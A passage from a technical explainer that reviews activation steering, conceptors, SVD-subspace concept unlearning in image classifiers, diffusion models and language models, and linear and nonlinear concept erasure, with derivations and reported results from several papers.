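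Covariances did not always help: when Singh and colleagues steered tweets in Standard American English towards African American English, matching only the means reduced the gap in sentiment classification as well as matching both means and covariances.

They also steered GPT-2 Large away from toxic text. For each prompt, they generated 25 continuations and recorded the toxicity of the worst one. The average was 0.39 without steering, 0.33 with matched means, and 0.29 with matched means and covariances. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a larger model predicts the text, rose from 24.7 without steering to 28.0 with matched means and 30.7 with both matched. A stronger mean shift might have lowered toxicity and raised perplexity by the same amounts as adding covariances, but the experiment did not test one.

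An edit of this kind is correct only for source activations. In the one-dimensional example, $x \mapsto 3+2x$ would send an activation that is already at the target mean of 3 to 9. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, point out that existing transport methods nevertheless treat every input as a source example. They add a gate $g(x)$ between 0 and 1, so that an edit $T$ becomes

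$$x \mapsto (1-g(x))\,x + g(x)\,T(x).$$

A logistic regression that separates source activations from neutral ones sets the gate for each token. Steering with the gate reduced toxicity and harmed the model's general performance less than steering without it.

### Concepts with several clusters

A single Gaussian may describe a concept badly. If toxic text forms separate clusters for insults and threats, the average shift may suit neither. Abdullaev and colleagues therefore extend transport to several clusters. Their method, CHaRS, divides the source and target activations into clusters with k-means, then matches source clusters with target clusters by optimal transport, which can split a cluster among several matches. Each matched pair gives a shift from the source cluster's mean to the target cluster's mean. CHaRS moves a new activation by a weighted average of these shifts, giving more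 weight to nearby source clusters. With one cluster on each side, the shift is the ordinary difference of means.

Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT, a transport method that scales and shifts each coordinate separately, so it accounts for variances but not for covariances between coordinates. A variant of CHaRS runs PCA on the shifts between clusters and keeps only the top components. The table shows the percentage of generated texts that a language model judged toxic.

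| Model | No steering | Linear-AcT | CHaRS | CHaRS with PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

CHaRS reduced toxicity more on all three models, although the difference on Gemma is small compared with the variation between runs. It also did slightly more harm to general ability. On Gemma, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 53.0 per cent without steering, 51.8 with Linear-AcT and 50.7 with CHaRS. In an image-generation test with 44 people, they preferred the pictures from CHaRS 79 per cent of the time for a "sketch" style, but only 54 per cent of the time for a "cyberpunk" style.

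These gains come from using several means instead of one, not from modelling the spread within clusters. CHaRS assumes that matched clusters have equal covariances, just as the difference of means does for whole groups, because estimating full covariance matrices for many clusters takes a lot of data. Abdullaev and colleagues also tried giving each cluster its own variances, but this did not improve the results.

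### Conceptors: a graded filter

Filters that keep the top $k$ eigenvectors treat the $k$-th direction as essential and the next one as worthless, even if their eigenvalues are nearly equal. A conceptor, which Herbert Jaeger introduced in 2014 to control recurrent neural networks, gives each direction a weight between 0 and 1. It is the matrix $E$ that reconstructs a set of activations as well as possible while paying a penalty for its own size:

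$$\min_E \; \mathbb{E}\|x-Ex\|^2 + \gamma^{-2}\|E\|_F^2,$$

where $\|E\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $E$. The setting $\gamma$, called the aperture, determines how much the filter lets through. Along an eigenvector of the uncentred second moment $M$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the problem is to choose a weight $f$ that minimises $(1-f)^2\lambda + \gamma^{-2}f^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

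$$f(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\gamma^{-2}}, \qquad E = M(M+\gamma^{-2}I)^{-1}.$$

In the running example, the eigenvalues are 9.53 and 1.47. With $\gamma=1$ the weights are 0.91 and 0.60, and with $\gamma=0.3$ they are 0.46 and 0.12. PCA with $k=1$ would use weights of 1 and 0.

In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, Postmus and Abreu (2024) replaced the activation $h$ with $\beta Eh$, where $\beta$ sets the overall scale. They computed $E$ from prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, then applied it to single words without demonstrations. The table shows how often GPT-J (6 billion parameters) gave the right answer. "Centred" means they first subtracted the average activation on ordinary text.

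| Task | Added vector | Added vector, centred | Conceptor | Conceptor, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| Capitalisation | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Capital cities | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% | 91.9% |

Centring changed the added vector's results a lot and the conceptor's only a little. With centring, conceptors still led by 9 to 27 percentage points on every task except capitalisation. Tuning probably does not explain this lead. Postmus and Abreu tried more settings for conceptors, but the same aperture and scale were best for every task on GPT-J.

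However, the comparison changes two things at once. Adding a vector keeps the original activation, while this conceptor replaces it and suppresses whatever the task examples do not share. A hard projection onto the top few components would do the same, so the comparison cannot show how much the graded weights contribute unless it also includes such a projection.

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, applied the method to sentiment, political leaning and depressive language. They report the share of 500 prompts on which the steered answer scored higher than the unsteered one, so 0.5 means no effect:

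| Model | Method | Sentiment | Politics | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Conceptor | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Contrast with random text | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Conceptor | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| | Contrast with random text | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

This result does not show an improvement over the usual difference of means, because the paper's "DiffMean" baseline is a different vector. It is the average of both poles, such as positive and negative sentences together, minus the average of random sentences, so it points towards emotional language in general.

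The conceptor also pools both poles, so it has a similar limitation. Swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" leaves $M$ and $E$ unchanged, so $E$ contains no information about which pole to steer towards. A consistent movement towards one pole must come from something else, such as a leaning the model already has. In a multiple-choice test on politics, Gemma 2 2B chose the left-leaning option 70 per cent of the time before steering and 84 per cent after.

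Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also count how many settings made the output degenerate, meaning more than twice as long as normal. Adding the concept's average activation did so in 58 per cent of settings, the contrast with random text in 30 per cent, and conceptors in 13 per cent when the edit mixed $Eh$ with the original activation. Replacing the activation with $Eh$ usually steered more strongly, but made the output degenerate in 38 per cent of settings.

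In practice, the weights are sometimes nearly all zero or one. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared layers using an aperture of 10, and the weights on Gemma 2 2B added up to between 196 and 198. The maximum was 200, because 200 sentences span at most 200 dimensions. Nearly every direction in the span of the training sentences therefore had a weight close to one, which made the conceptor almost an ordinary projection onto that span. The sum still varied slightly between layers, and on most datasets it was higher in layers where a linear classifier could detect the concept better, with correlations of up to 0.96.

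Conceptors can also be used to suppress a concept, by replacing $E$ with $I-E$. In a multiple-choice test, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues combined a conceptor for abortion with the negation of one for LGBTQ rights. The probability of answers about abortion alone rose from 0.20 to 0.27, and that of answers about LGBTQ rights alone fell from 0.31 to 0.22. The weights of $I-E$, $\gamma^{-2}/(\lambda+\gamma^{-2})$, are never exactly zero, so it shrinks the covariance with a label but does not reduce it to zero, which LEACE's definition of erasure requires.

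## How are SVD subspaces used to unlearn concepts?

Attribute removal needs labelled activations, and it succeeds when no predictor of a given kind can recover the label from them. Unlearning uses two sets of examples instead of labels. The forget set contains examples of what the model should stop recognising or producing, such as photographs of cats or prompts for a certain painter's style. The retain set contains examples on which the model should behave as before. Success usually means that the model's output changes on the forget set and stays the same on the retain set. Engineers tend to edit the weights directly, because anyone who has the model's files can switch off an edit that runs separately.

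An SVD of activations on a forget set of cat photographs finds directions for fur, grass and lighting as well as for cats, so the forget set alone doesn't identify the concept. The model also needs those shared features for photographs of dogs. A retain set makes it possible to check which of the directions also appear in the activations on other examples.

### Forget and retain subspaces

Let the columns of $X_f$ be a layer's activations on the forget set. The left singular vectors of $X_f$ are the eigenvectors of $X_fX_f^\top$, which is the uncentred second moment times the number of examples. The top $k$ of these vectors form the columns of $U_f$, and $P_f = U_fU_f^\top$ projects onto the forget subspace. The same steps on the retain set give $P_r$.

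The simplest edit, $I-P_f$, deletes the whole forget subspace, including any directions that the retain set needs. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, derive a compromise. They look for the matrix closest to $I-P_f$ that changes nothing in the retain subspace:

$$\min_E \|E-(I-P_f)\|_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad EP_r=P_r.$$

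Any matrix $E$ is the sum of $EP_r$, which the constraint fixes, and $E(I-P_r)$, which is free. The free part comes closest to the target when it equals $(I-P_f)(I-P_r)$. Adding the two parts gives

$$E = P_r + (I-P_f)(I-P_r) = I - P_f(I-P_r).$$

This edit projects the part of an activation outside the retain subspace onto the forget subspace, then subtracts the result from the activation. Replacing a layer's weights $B$ with $BE$, where $E$ is the matrix that performs the edit, applies it to the layer's input and adds no computation when the model runs.

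Suppose that each subspace is a single line, with unit vector $u$ for the forget set and $r$ for the retain set, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. Then $Er = r$ and

$$Eu = u - u\sin^2\theta = \cos^2\theta\; u.$$

The edit removes $u$ completely at a right angle but leaves half of it at 45 degrees. The formula fully preserves the retain set, so the angle limits how much of $u$ it can remove.

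### Forgetting image classes

Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, use this formula to make image classifiers forget a class. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on a small sample of images from the retained classes and from the class to forget, and record the inputs to every linear and convolutional layer. A convolution becomes a matrix multiplication once its input is cut into patches.
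2. Compute the SVD of each set of activations, without subtracting the mean.
3. Give each direction a weight that depends on $\rho_i$, its share of the sum of squared singular values:

$$w_i = \frac{\alpha\rho_i}{(\alpha-1)\rho_i+1}.$$

4. Build $P_f$ and $P_r$ as $\sum_i w_iu_iu_i^\top$, and replace each layer's weights $B$ with $BE$.
5. Repeat with several values of $\alpha$ for each set, and keep the pair with the highest value of $\mathrm{acc}_r(1-\mathrm{acc}_f)$, where $\mathrm{acc}_r$ and $\mathrm{acc}_f$ are the accuracies on retained and forgotten classes.

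The weights, which resemble those of a conceptor, are essential because Kodge and colleagues keep all the singular vectors. Without weights, $P_f$ and $P_r$ would both be the identity matrix, so $E$ would be too and the model would forget nothing.

A larger $\alpha$ brings weaker directions into the subspace. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best values of $\alpha$ were 3 for the forget set and 100 for the retain set. With these values, a direction with a 10 per cent share has a weight of 0.25 in the forget set but 0.92 in the retain set. If the direction has that share in both sets, the edit shrinks it by only 2 per cent. If it has that share in the forget set and none in the retain set, the edit shrinks it by a quarter in that layer, and the effect can build up over many layers. Consistent with such a build-up, accuracy on the forgotten class rose when Kodge and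 colleagues left more of the early layers unedited.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Each row averages ten runs that forgot different classes.

| Data and model | Retained classes, before | Retained classes, after | Forgotten class, before | Forgotten class, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 91.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 94.9 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 76.6 | 73.6 | 74.3 | 0.3 |
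| ImageNet, VGG11 | 68.6 | 66.4 | 72.6 | 0.6 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 80.6 | 0.2 |

On ImageNet, the method needed only 500 images of the forgotten class and one image of each of the other 999 classes. Selective synaptic dampening, a competing method that shrinks the weights most important to the forget set, did slightly better on the ViT when it had ten times as many retained images, keeping 79.9 per cent accuracy. With only 999 retained images, its accuracy fell to 55.0 per cent, and the model still recognised the forgotten class 20 per cent of the time.

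Forgetting a class damages similar classes more than these averages show. When the ViT forgot the Tibetan terrier, its accuracy on all retained classes fell by about one percentage point, but on the five classes it most often confused with that breed, accuracy fell from 80.8 to 54.4 per cent. In VGG11 it fell from 63.6 to 14.4 per cent. This may be partly because the edit used only one image per retained class. A direction that appears in only one of 999 images has a share of about 0.1 per cent at most. With the ViT's usual setting of $\alpha=100$, its weight in $P_r$ is then at most 0.09, so the edit barely protects it. This can't be the full explanation, because VGG11 used $\alpha=3000$, which raises the maximum weight to 0.75, and still lost more accuracy on similar classes.

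Leaving a class similar to the forgotten one out of the retain set altogether also hurts accuracy on that class. Kodge and colleagues made VGG11 forget cats nine times, each time omitting a different class from the retain set. Accuracy on dogs fell by 13.7 percentage points when dogs were omitted, while no other omitted class lost more than 1.7 points.

The method assumes that forget and retain activations have clearly different distributions. Kodge and colleagues say that forgetting a random subset of the training data would require a modified method. Under the formula, any edit affects both sets alike because a random subset of every class has about the same singular vectors and shares as the rest of the data.

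### Editing a text-to-image model in two seconds

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. A text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token, called an embedding, and cross-attention layers use these vectors to guide each step. Each cross-attention layer multiplies an embedding $e$ by two matrices to get a key, $B_Ke$, and a value, $B_Ve$. The keys determine how much each part of the image attends to each token, and the values determine what information that part receives.

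*CURE* (Das Biswas, Roy and Roy, 2025) computes the SVD of the token embeddings for the concepts to forget and to retain. It weights the directions with the same formula as Deep Unlearning, builds $E$, and replaces $B_K$ and $B_V$ with $B_KE$ and $B_VE$. It sets $\alpha$ to 2, or to 5 for explicit content. The edit changes 2.23 per cent of the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and takes about two seconds, whereas the fine-tuning method ESD takes about 75 minutes.

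GPT-4o judged whether the images still showed the artist's style, and an image classifier was used to identify objects. The table shows how often the style or object was recognised.

| Concept removed | Removed concept, before | Removed concept, after | Other concepts, before | Other concepts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 95% | 30% | 95% | 94% |
| Kelly McKernan's style | 80% | 35% | 83% | 94% |
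| Ten kinds of object (average) | 78.2% | 1.3% | 78.2% | 79.6% |

On prompts likely to produce explicit images, CURE reduced the number of nude body parts that a detector found from 646 to 11. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), an earlier method that takes about one second, left 126. For objects, UCE was nearly as good as CURE, at 2.6 per cent for removed objects and 79.8 per cent for the others.

The experiments with objects, explicit content and celebrities used no retain concepts, so $P_r$ is zero and $E$ is $I-P_f$. The results therefore don't show how well the retain projector works. They do suggest that, for fairly distinct objects, deleting the weighted forget subspace causes little damage on its own.

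The weighting also makes CURE weaker when it removes many concepts at once. Suppose that each of $N$ concepts has one direction, and that these are orthogonal and equally strong. Each then has a share of $1/N$ and a weight of

$$w = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1+N}.$$

With $\alpha=2$, the weight is 1 for a single concept, 0.18 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. Real embeddings overlap, but an experiment by Moon and colleagues shows the same trend. They used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to score how well images matched prompts for erased styles. The score was 21.2 when CURE erased one style, 26.3 for fifty and 26.4 for a hundred. Styles meant to be kept scored 25.7 or 25.8 throughout, so CURE no longer noticeably erased styles when given fifty or more. Raising $\alpha$ with the number of concepts would offset the dilution.

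### Why use cross-attention activations?

Users can describe a concept in many ways, and the embeddings of a few short prompts may not cover all of these descriptions. Moon and colleagues therefore collect activations while the model generates images. The output of a cross-attention layer depends on the unfinished image as well as the prompt, so it changes from step to step.

To compare text embeddings with cross-attention activations, Moon and colleagues took six short prompts for each concept, such as "a photo of" followed by a character's name, and computed an SVD basis from each source. They projected the data onto each basis and trained a linear classifier to separate the target concept from nine similar ones. On new prompts with more varied wording, the classifier recognised the target 12.0 per cent of the time with the text basis and 64.3 per cent with the activation basis, even when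 both bases came from only six vectors. They report only recall, the share of target prompts that the classifier identified. A classifier that labelled too many prompts as the target would also have high recall, so the comparison also needs a false-positive rate.

Their editing method, Cross-Attention Subspace Erasure (CASE), works as follows:

1. Generate images from each forget prompt with ten random starting points and ten denoising steps. Average each layer's cross-attention output over the image, which gives 600 vectors per layer for six prompts.
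2. Do the same for the retain prompts. For artists, characters and celebrities, these are six prompts for each of nine other concepts in the same category.
3. For each set and layer, keep the top singular vectors that make up 95 per cent of the squared singular values, and compute $E$.
4. Replace $B_K$ with $EB_K$ and $B_V$ with $EB_V$ in all 16 cross-attention layers.

Here $E$ comes before the weights because it acts on their output. This makes sense for values. An attention head outputs a weighted average of values, so if the attention weights stay fixed, multiplying every value by $E$ multiplies the output by $E$. Keys affect only the attention weights, and the derivation does not explain why directions found in the output should also matter for keys. The paper's ablations do not test editing only the values.

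Moon and colleagues tested ten concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 10,000 varied prompts for each. The table gives the share of images in which a detector found the concept. "Others" means similar concepts that the model should keep.

| Category | Target, unedited | Target, CURE | Target, CASE | Others, unedited | Others, CURE | Others, CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists | 0.655 | 0.427 | 0.207 | 0.636 | 0.587 | 0.601 |
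| Characters | 0.855 | 0.463 | 0.077 | 0.663 | 0.583 | 0.598 |
| Celebrities | 0.685 | 0.482 | 0.102 | 0.621 | 0.589 | 0.607 |
| Nudity | 0.377 | 0.263 | 0.016 | 0.609 | 0.574 | 0.402 |

CURE did much worse here than in its developers' tests, which used 20 prompts per artist. UCE erased characters and celebrities more strongly than CASE, reducing their scores to 0.011 and 0.002, but it also reduced the scores for other concepts to 0.482 and 0.474.

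The comparison with CURE changes both the filter and the source of the activations. A cleaner test replaced only CASE's activation basis, using a text basis instead. The average target score rose from 0.139 to 0.392, while the score for other concepts barely changed, from 0.606 to 0.613. The activations must also come from several denoising steps, since using just one left the target score at 0.741.

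When CASE was used to remove the character Pikachu without any retain prompts, it suppressed Pikachu almost completely but also badly damaged other characters. Adding retain prompts repaired this damage but weakened suppression, quickly with a text basis and slowly with an activation basis. The $\cos^2\theta$ formula may explain the quick loss with text. Two prompts that differ only in a character's name may have very similar text embeddings, which would make the angle between the subspaces small and leave much of the target intact.

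When CASE erased many styles at once, this time without retain prompts, it had the opposite problem to CURE. The CLIP score for erased styles stayed between 16 and 17, but the score for styles it should have kept fell from 25.1 with one erased style to 19.6 with a hundred. CASE adds whole directions to the forget subspace until it reaches the 95 per cent cut-off, so the deleted subspace can grow with the number of concepts.

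### Confining the edit to a null space

The methods above choose what to delete and then spare whatever the retain set needs. One can also work in reverse: find the subspace of inputs that must not change, and do all the forgetting in the directions that remain. If $D$ is any change to a layer's weights, replacing it with $D(I-P_r)$ guarantees that

$$D(I-P_r)\,x = 0 \quad\text{for every } x \text{ in the retain subspace},$$

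so the retain subspace lies in the null space of the new weight change.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, apply this to image models. They look for a weight change that makes a layer treat the target's embedding $c$ as a neutral replacement $c^*$, while leaving a list of preserved embeddings alone. With $n = (I-P_r)c$, the part of the target outside the retain subspace, the smallest such change is

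$$D = \frac{B(c^*-c)\,n^\top}{\|n\|^2}.$$

Since $n^\top c=\|n\|^2$, the edited layer maps $c$ to exactly $Bc^*$. Every preserved embedding is orthogonal to $n$, so its output stays the same.

UCE, by contrast, minimises the total error over target and preserved embeddings, so it may not fit any of them exactly. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a preserved embedding is correlated with the target in a suitably rescaled space, UCE must change the preserved embedding's output by at least a certain fraction of the change in the target's output. In their test with ten objects, the null-space edit reduced recognition of the target from 85.9 to 0.8 per cent and lowered accuracy on the other objects by 2.4 percentage points. UCE reduced target recognition to 7.8 per cent and lowered accuracy on the others by 6.7 points.

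Even the null-space edit did not preserve the other objects perfectly. Zhang and colleagues explain that the text encoder adds information about each token's position and mixes tokens through attention, so the vectors that reach the edited layer differ from the ones on the list. When they edited the embedding layer of another model, FLUX, the drop was only 0.6 points.

### Hazardous and harmless requests in language models

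The material a language model should forget can closely resemble material it should keep. For example, defensive and offensive computer security share most of their vocabulary. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) therefore builds the retain subspace from harmless questions that closely resemble hazardous ones, rather than from general text. The aim is to make the model less helpful with hazardous requests without affecting its responses to similar harmless ones.

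The method, OBU, collects the inputs to a layer at every token of 2,076 harmless questions and averages $xx^\top$ over them. Ronchetti calls the result the "boundary covariance", but it is an uncentred second moment. OBU keeps the top eigenvectors that make up a share $\tau$ of the total, usually 95 per cent, as the retain subspace. By definition, the part of the harmless activations outside this subspace has at most $1-\tau$ of their mean squared length. It follows that

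$$\mathbb{E}\|D(I-P_r)x\|^2 \;\le\; \|D\|^2\,(1-\tau)\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2,$$

where $\|D\|$ is the largest singular value of $D$. So harmless inputs are safe only up to a limit that depends on the size of the weight change.

Ronchetti tests two ways of choosing $D$, both on the attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers. The first, projected LoRA, trains a small addition to the weights to make hazardous text less probable, and passes its input through $I-P_r$. The second, a closed-form edit, computes $P_f$ from hazardous text and sets $D=-BP_f$. The new weights are then

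$$B - BP_f(I-P_r) = BE,$$

which is the same edit that Moon and colleagues derived.

The table shows results at $\tau=0.95$, in per cent. "Hazardous answered" is the share of 519 new hazardous requests that the model complied with. The two knowledge tests are multiple-choice, and guessing would score 25 per cent on average.

| Model | Edit | Hazardous answered | Hazard-related knowledge | General knowledge |
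|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | None | 22.5 | 49.3 | 73.9 |
| | Projected LoRA | 3.9 | 48.0 | 72.9 |
| | Closed form | 22.2 | 48.2 | 73.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 30.6 | 41.1 | 57.1 |
| | Projected LoRA | 23.3 | 40.6 | 56.3 |
| | Closed form | 40.8 | 39.1 | 54.6 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | None | 78.0 | 38.4 | 52.4 |
| | Projected LoRA | 66.9 | 28.1 | 32.3 |
| | Closed form | 73.2 | 31.5 | 41.1 |
| SmolLM3 3B | None | 98.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 |
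| | Projected LoRA | 99.6 | 42.1 | 58.2 |
| | Closed form | 99.6 | 41.6 | 57.3 |

Projected LoRA made three models refuse more often, Qwen most of all, but Qwen and Gemma kept most of their hazard-related knowledge. SmolLM3, which almost never refused before the edit, did not refuse more often after it. Ronchetti concludes that the edit mainly steers a model towards refusals it already tends to give. Granite lost hazard-related knowledge, but it also lost up to 20 points of general knowledge, which the harmless questions evidently did not protect. The closed-form edit made Gemma answer hazardous requests more often.

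Every edited model answered at least 99.6 per cent of the harmless questions, though the correctness of the answers was not measured. The experiment also gives little evidence that the projection was necessary. As a control, Ronchetti trained Qwen in the same way without it. The control complied with 4.2 per cent of direct hazardous requests, compared with 1.5 per cent for projected LoRA. But when results were averaged over prompts that began with zero, one, two or four harmless examples, the control complied with 1.3 per cent and projected LoRA with 10.0 per cent. Neither version refused more harmless questions than the unedited model. Ronchetti suggests that training without the projection damages the model's processing of the harmless examples. General-knowledge scores for the control would help to test this.

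The retain subspace seemed to leave enough dimensions free for the edit. With 100 harmless questions, it took up an average of 8.0 per cent of the dimensions in the layers that OBU edits. Its share was probably larger in the actual edits, which used over 2,000 questions. In the residual stream at middle depths, its share rose from 16.0 to 26.6 per cent when the number of questions increased from 100 to 500.

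### Why weight edits need the uncentred second moment

A layer multiplies the whole activation by its weights, including the mean. For a weight change $D$ and activations with mean $\mu$, covariance $C$ and second moment $M=C+\mu\mu^\top$, the mean squared change in the output is

$$\mathbb{E}\|Dx\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(DMD^\top) = \mathrm{tr}(DCD^\top) + \|D\mu\|^2.$$

Protecting only the directions of $C$ makes the first term on the right small but does not limit the second. Suppose one coordinate equals 5 on every harmless input. Its variance is zero, so PCA on the covariance matrix leaves that direction open to editing. Changing the coordinate's weight by 0.1 would then shift the layer's output by 0.5 on each of these inputs. The same direction contributes 25 to the total in $M$, so an edit based on $M$ would very likely protect it.

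Label erasure instead requires subtracting the mean activation, because adding the same vector to every activation does not help predict a label. SAL probably had to delete an extra direction because the mean was not subtracted.

Ronchetti calls the uncentred matrix "mathematically required", but it is required only if the edit leaves the layer's constant term unchanged. Subtracting $D\mu$ from that term would change the output by $D(x-\mu)$, making the centred covariance the right matrix. LEACE's constant term serves the same purpose.

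Using $M$ has a drawback when a threshold decides how many directions to protect. A long mean vector can account for most of the total, so the threshold may be reached before the subspace covers much of what varies between inputs. This may have happened in Gemma at layer 17, where five of 2,560 directions made up 90 per cent of the total for 500 questions. A layer at a similar depth in Qwen needed 363. The mean can also cause problems in the forget set. With no retain set to protect the average activation that all images share, $P_f$ may include it, which could explain part of the damage when CASE removed nudity.

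### What happens when the subspaces overlap?

Two other methods remove the retain component from the forget directions before building the projector. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) does this for directions from text tokens in image models. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) does it for class means in image classifiers. It removes the part of the forgotten class's mean that a combination of the retained classes' means can reproduce, and reduces the next layer's sensitivity to the remainder.

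With one forget direction $u$ and one retain direction $r$, all of these edits leave $r$ unchanged, but their effects on $u$ differ. "Remainder only" below deletes the part of $u$ that is orthogonal to $r$. "Exact" is the null-space edit of Zhang and colleagues with zero as the replacement. It amounts to an oblique projection that deletes $u$ and keeps $r$, much as SPLINCE does for labels. "Left" is the length of $u$ after the edit, and "change" is the farthest the edit can move an activation of length one.

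| Angle between $u$ and $r$ | $I-P_f(I-P_r)$: left | Change | Remainder only: left | Change | Exact: left | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 10° | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 1 | 0 | 5.76 |

When the directions are close, the first edit does almost nothing. The exact edit always removes the concept, but it can greatly distort activations in neither set. Deleting only the remainder leaves a vector that points along $r$, so later layers can no longer distinguish the forgotten concept from a weaker version of the retained one. At small angles, the remainder may be mostly sampling error, but the edit still deletes it at full strength. Hatami and colleagues skip a class when its remainder is almost zero and make smaller edits in early layers, where classes share more features.

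If the forget subspace lies entirely inside the retain subspace, the first edit does not change the model, and the other two have no direction to use. If the subspaces overlap only partly, it is also unclear which set should take priority. Das Biswas and colleagues give "nude anime" as an example, since it belongs both to a concept they want to forget and to one they want to keep. Their formula restores whatever the two subspaces share, so adding anime to the retain set can bring back some of what the edit was meant to remove.

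## Can the removed information be recovered?

Even if an edit passes a linear test, a nonlinear predictor may still find the concept in the edited activations, later layers may rebuild it, or the model may behave as it did before. One of these failures does not imply the others. For example, a classifier can detect gender in activations even when no later layer uses that information, and a model can stop stating a fact that its activations still contain.

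### Equal means, unequal spreads

Suppose that one coordinate $x$ of the edited activations is Gaussian with mean zero in two equally common classes, with variance 1 in the first and 9 in the second. Its covariance with the label is zero, so LEACE and centred SAL leave it alone, and logistic regression gives it no weight. But $x^2$ averages 1 in the first class and 9 in the second. The second class is more likely when its density is higher:

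$$\tfrac13 e^{-x^2/18} > e^{-x^2/2} \iff x^2 > \tfrac94\ln 3 \approx 2.47.$$

This quadratic rule is right 74 per cent of the time. An affine edit that does not use the label can fix the problem only by deleting the coordinate, because rescaling $x$ leaves one variance nine times the other.

Real activations contain a lot of nonlinear information, so in the GloVe test by Shao and colleagues, nonlinear classifiers could still detect gender even after 30 deletions with SAL. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) found that a kernel classifier could still identify gender with over 99 per cent accuracy after linear erasure.

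### Erasing with kernels

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues tried to remove this information by editing a kernel's features instead of the activations. They searched for a direction to delete from the features while training a linear classifier to predict gender from what remained. Later layers cannot use the edited feature vector, and it may not match any possible activation, so the researchers trained a neural network to produce ordinary activations whose features are close to the edited ones.

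The edit protected against classifiers with the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could still recover gender, because equalising the class averages of one set of features need not equalise those of another. A quadratic kernel's features are the coordinates and their products, so an edit that uses it can at best match the classes' means and second moments. For example, let $x$ be $-1$ with probability $\tfrac23$ and $2$ with probability $\tfrac13$ in one class, and let the other class be its mirror image. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 2, but $x^3-3x$ is always $2$ in the first class and $-2$ in the second.

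In principle, an RBF kernel avoids this limit, because two distributions with the same averages for all its features must be identical. But in practice, the method estimates these averages from a sample, approximates the kernel, and uses an imperfect network to map back to activations.

A classifier's failure to predict an attribute is also weak evidence that the information is gone. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes an edit after which a neural network predicted the attribute no better than chance, while an RBF classifier was right about 80 per cent of the time. After a kernel method reduced the number of dimensions, the neural network did about as well as the RBF classifier. The information was still there, but in a form that was hard to learn. A deterministic edit that only rearranges the activations may be reversible, so real erasure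 requires the classes to have the same distribution.

### MANCE: following the local shape of the data

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, a paper from July 2026, combine LEACE with two further edits. The full version, which they call MANCE++, works as follows:

1. Apply LEACE to make the class means equal.
2. Subtract one class's covariance matrix from the other's. Find the two eigenvectors of the result with the largest absolute eigenvalues, and delete them with an orthogonal projection.
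3. Train a neural network to predict the concept, and compute the gradient of its prediction at each activation.
4. Find each activation's nearest neighbours among the unedited activations and run PCA on them. Project the gradient onto the top components, giving more weight to those with larger singular values.
5. Move the activation along the resulting direction, by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 60 rounds, retraining the network every eight rounds.

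In the one-coordinate example above, step 2 deletes the coordinate. The local PCA in step 4 restricts the edit to directions in which nearby natural activations vary. Avitan and colleagues expect this to damage other information less than moving activations freely would.

They tested 13 language models on three concepts: sycophancy, gender and safety. For each concept, they also chose a property to preserve, such as profession when removing gender. "Leakage" below is the accuracy of a newly trained neural network minus that of always guessing the most common class, in percentage points. Each pair of columns has a different limit on the accuracy lost on the preserved property. "At chance" is the number of settings with almost no leakage, out of those in which the method stayed within that limit.

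| Method | Leakage, loss ≤ 1 point | At chance | Leakage, loss ≤ 5 points | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| LEACE and step 2 | 9.6 | 12 of 30 | 8.9 | 16 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ without local PCA | 5.7 | 7 of 20 | 10.0 | 11 of 32 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

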